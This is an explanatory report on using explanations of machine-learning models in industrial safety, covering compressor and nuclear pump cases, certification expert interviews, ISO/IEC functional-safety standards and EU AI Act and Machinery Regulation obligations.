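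After an accident, investigators can use explanations to reconstruct what the model responded to. To make this possible, the plant has to store the readings, the model version and the settings of the explanation method. It should also store the explanation that the operator saw, because a new calculation may give a different one. In a gas-turbine example from the doctoral thesis *Bridging the Gap* (Amin, 2026), LIME produced two different explanations for the same record. Even an exact reconstruction covers only the model's part in the accident, so investigators still have to look for physical causes, such as a stuck valve.

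Finally, an explanation can help an operator decide whether to overrule the model. If the model reports a low risk but the explanation shows that this depends on a sensor the operator knows to be faulty, the operator can stop the compressor. If the explanation turns out to be misleading, stopping unnecessarily is usually the safer mistake. Using an explanation to dismiss an alarm is much more dangerous, because an operator who blames a drifting sensor may be right nine times and miss a real fault the tenth time. The plant could require a reading from another instrument before anyone dismisses such an alarm, and it should not allow the operator to bypass the automatic shutdown based on an explanation.

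### Pumps in nuclear power stations

In nuclear power, explanations can help operators justify decisions to regulators and their own staff. Amin and colleagues point out that a predicted fault may lead the operator to take a station offline while engineers investigate, which costs money in maintenance and lost electricity. They turned SHAP results into sentences because most of the staff who have to act on the prediction are not experts in machine learning.

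Amin's thesis goes further by comparing explanations with physics. The main case is a model of wear in a pump's thrust bearing, with separate analyses for normal operation and refuelling. Amin sorted the data into categories using the pump affinity laws and checked whether categories derived from SHAP matched those from the laws. Under these laws, a given pump's flow rises in proportion to its speed, its pressure with the square of speed, and its power with the cube. A pump that turns 10% faster therefore delivers about 10% more flow at 21% more pressure, and needs 33% more power.

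Checking an explanation against the laws that describe how a pump responds to changes in speed is better than asking engineers whether a ranking looks sensible, because the laws don't depend on the model or on anyone's impression of it. However, the laws don't cover how long the pump's bearing will last. Agreement with them makes it more plausible that the model has learned something real about the pump, but doesn't show that its predictions of wear are accurate, or even that the explanation is faithful. If the explanation and the laws disagree, the fault could lie with the model, the explanation or the data.

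Another case in the thesis is a prediction of vibration in the gearbox of a boiler feed pump. The two most important inputs were the two latest vibration readings. Using them is a sensible way to forecast vibration, but an engineer learns almost nothing from them about why the gearbox is vibrating.

### What certification experts think

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts between January and March 2024 about using explanations in certifying AI. All the experts came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland, and all had some knowledge of both AI and certification. They considered explainability important, but most said that developers did not routinely use explainability methods.

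The experts disagreed about how much explanations would influence certification. Some expected little influence, either because measured performance would matter more or because explanation methods are not robust enough for complex models. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a tool that helps find them should be part of it. They saw explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost all the experts doubted that anyone can really measure explainability, at least without user studies.

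Explanations had helped the experts find errors, check whether a model was plausible and understand their data. But some projects had failed because the intended users could not understand the explanations or had no time for them, or because nobody had the expertise to check a correlation the method had found. Several experts used SHAP because it is free and easy to apply, although they doubted its reliability.

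Two interviewees raised a problem specific to certification. Certifiers normally check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, and they assume that the evidence is correct. But an explanation can be wrong even when nobody intends to deceive them. So either the manufacturer has to guarantee that the explanation is correct, which Fresz and colleagues consider hardly possible at present, or the certifier has to examine how the manufacturer produced it. Few certifiers are likely to have the expertise for that.

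Another expert pointed out that ordinary software testing relies on similar inputs producing similar behaviour. If a simple controller closes the valve correctly at 11.5 bar, it will almost certainly do so at 11.6 bar. With a neural network, it is hard to say which inputs are similar enough for one test to cover them all.

The car industry already gives explanations a limited role. According to Fresz and colleagues, the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether a model bases its decisions on relevant data, and developers can include this in a test's pass criteria. This use seems reasonable because the analysis can expose a faulty model, though passing it doesn't prove that a model is safe.

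These are the opinions of 15 people, not measurements of how certified systems perform. Fresz and colleagues think more interviews would not have changed the main result. But they recruited the participants through their own networks, so experts elsewhere may disagree.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers three ways of combining AI with safety functions. Engineers can put AI inside a safety function, use a conventional safety function to protect people from equipment that AI controls, or use AI to help design a safety function. For the compressor, a conventional shutdown that works whatever the model predicts would be the easiest to defend. TR 5469 is an informative technical report, so it sets no requirements that a plant could certify its system against.

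Standards committees are developing a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, to follow it. ISO/IEC describe the series as a guide for people who develop safety-related systems with AI. It has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples, and also covers how security threats could affect safety. The part with examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so the complete series is unlikely to be available to plants before 2027.

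### When EU law treats the model as high-risk

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places most of its requirements on high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together.

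Under Article 6, an industrial system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product that certain EU laws cover, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an outside body to assess the product. This applies whether or not the supplier sells the model separately from the machine.

The amended act defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. A system used only for aspects of quality control, performance or convenience unrelated to safety is not a safety component. But if its failure would endanger health and safety, it is one, whatever the supplier calls it.

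There is also a separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the act. It includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These are likely classifications for some typical systems, though the details of each product could change them:

| System | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Camera that rejects biscuits for their colour | Not high-risk |
| Model that warns of a sticking valve while all tests and shutdowns remain | Probably not high-risk, unless the supplier presents it as a means of preventing accidents |
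| Model that determines whether technicians test the valve | Probably a safety component, and high-risk if the equipment needs an outside assessment |
| Safety component in a public gas or electricity supply | High-risk under Annex III, with some exceptions |

The Omnibus postponed the main requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A plant that buys such a system in 2029 may therefore get less documentation than it expects.

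### Machinery and pressure equipment

The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the act's main requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements for high-risk AI to the EU Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should not, in principle, have to assess the AI component under one law and the complete machine under another.

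The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. It requires an outside assessment for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The requirement clearly covers a model that keeps learning in the plant, but it's less clear whether it covers one that stops learning before delivery.

The AI Act still applies directly to pressure equipment. A supplier may therefore have to follow the Machinery Regulation for a model that protects a compressor and the AI Act for one that protects the pressure vessel beside it. The Commission can limit some of the act's requirements where the law on pressure equipment already provides equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify such cases.

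### What the law requires of an explanation

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the plant to interpret its output and use it appropriately, but the Act does not require the system to explain each prediction. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and what could reduce its accuracy. They must also describe any features that help explain its output, but only "where applicable". A supplier could probably comply without a heatmap by providing a clear score, a threshold, measured error rates and good instructions.

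Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it, stop it safely, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI. It mentions interpretation tools as one aid to understanding the output. A tool that looks convincing when the model is wrong could undermine the other requirements, so a supplier should test it with the people who will use it.

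Other articles are closer to what a safety assessor needs. Article 9 requires the supplier to test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen in advance, and to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Article 15 requires suitable accuracy and robustness, which may involve backup or fail-safe arrangements. Article 12 requires automatic logs, and suppliers must keep those they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short for the compressor, where a valve could stick years before anyone needs it. The new rules for machinery have to reflect all these requirements.

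Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, but it gives no such right to an engineer who wants to understand an alarm or a technician who finds a compressor stopped. It covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that an organisation bases on a system listed in Annex III, except for safety components in gas, electricity and other critical infrastructure. If a factory used AI to rate its inspectors and dismissed one because of the result, that inspector could ask what part the AI had played.
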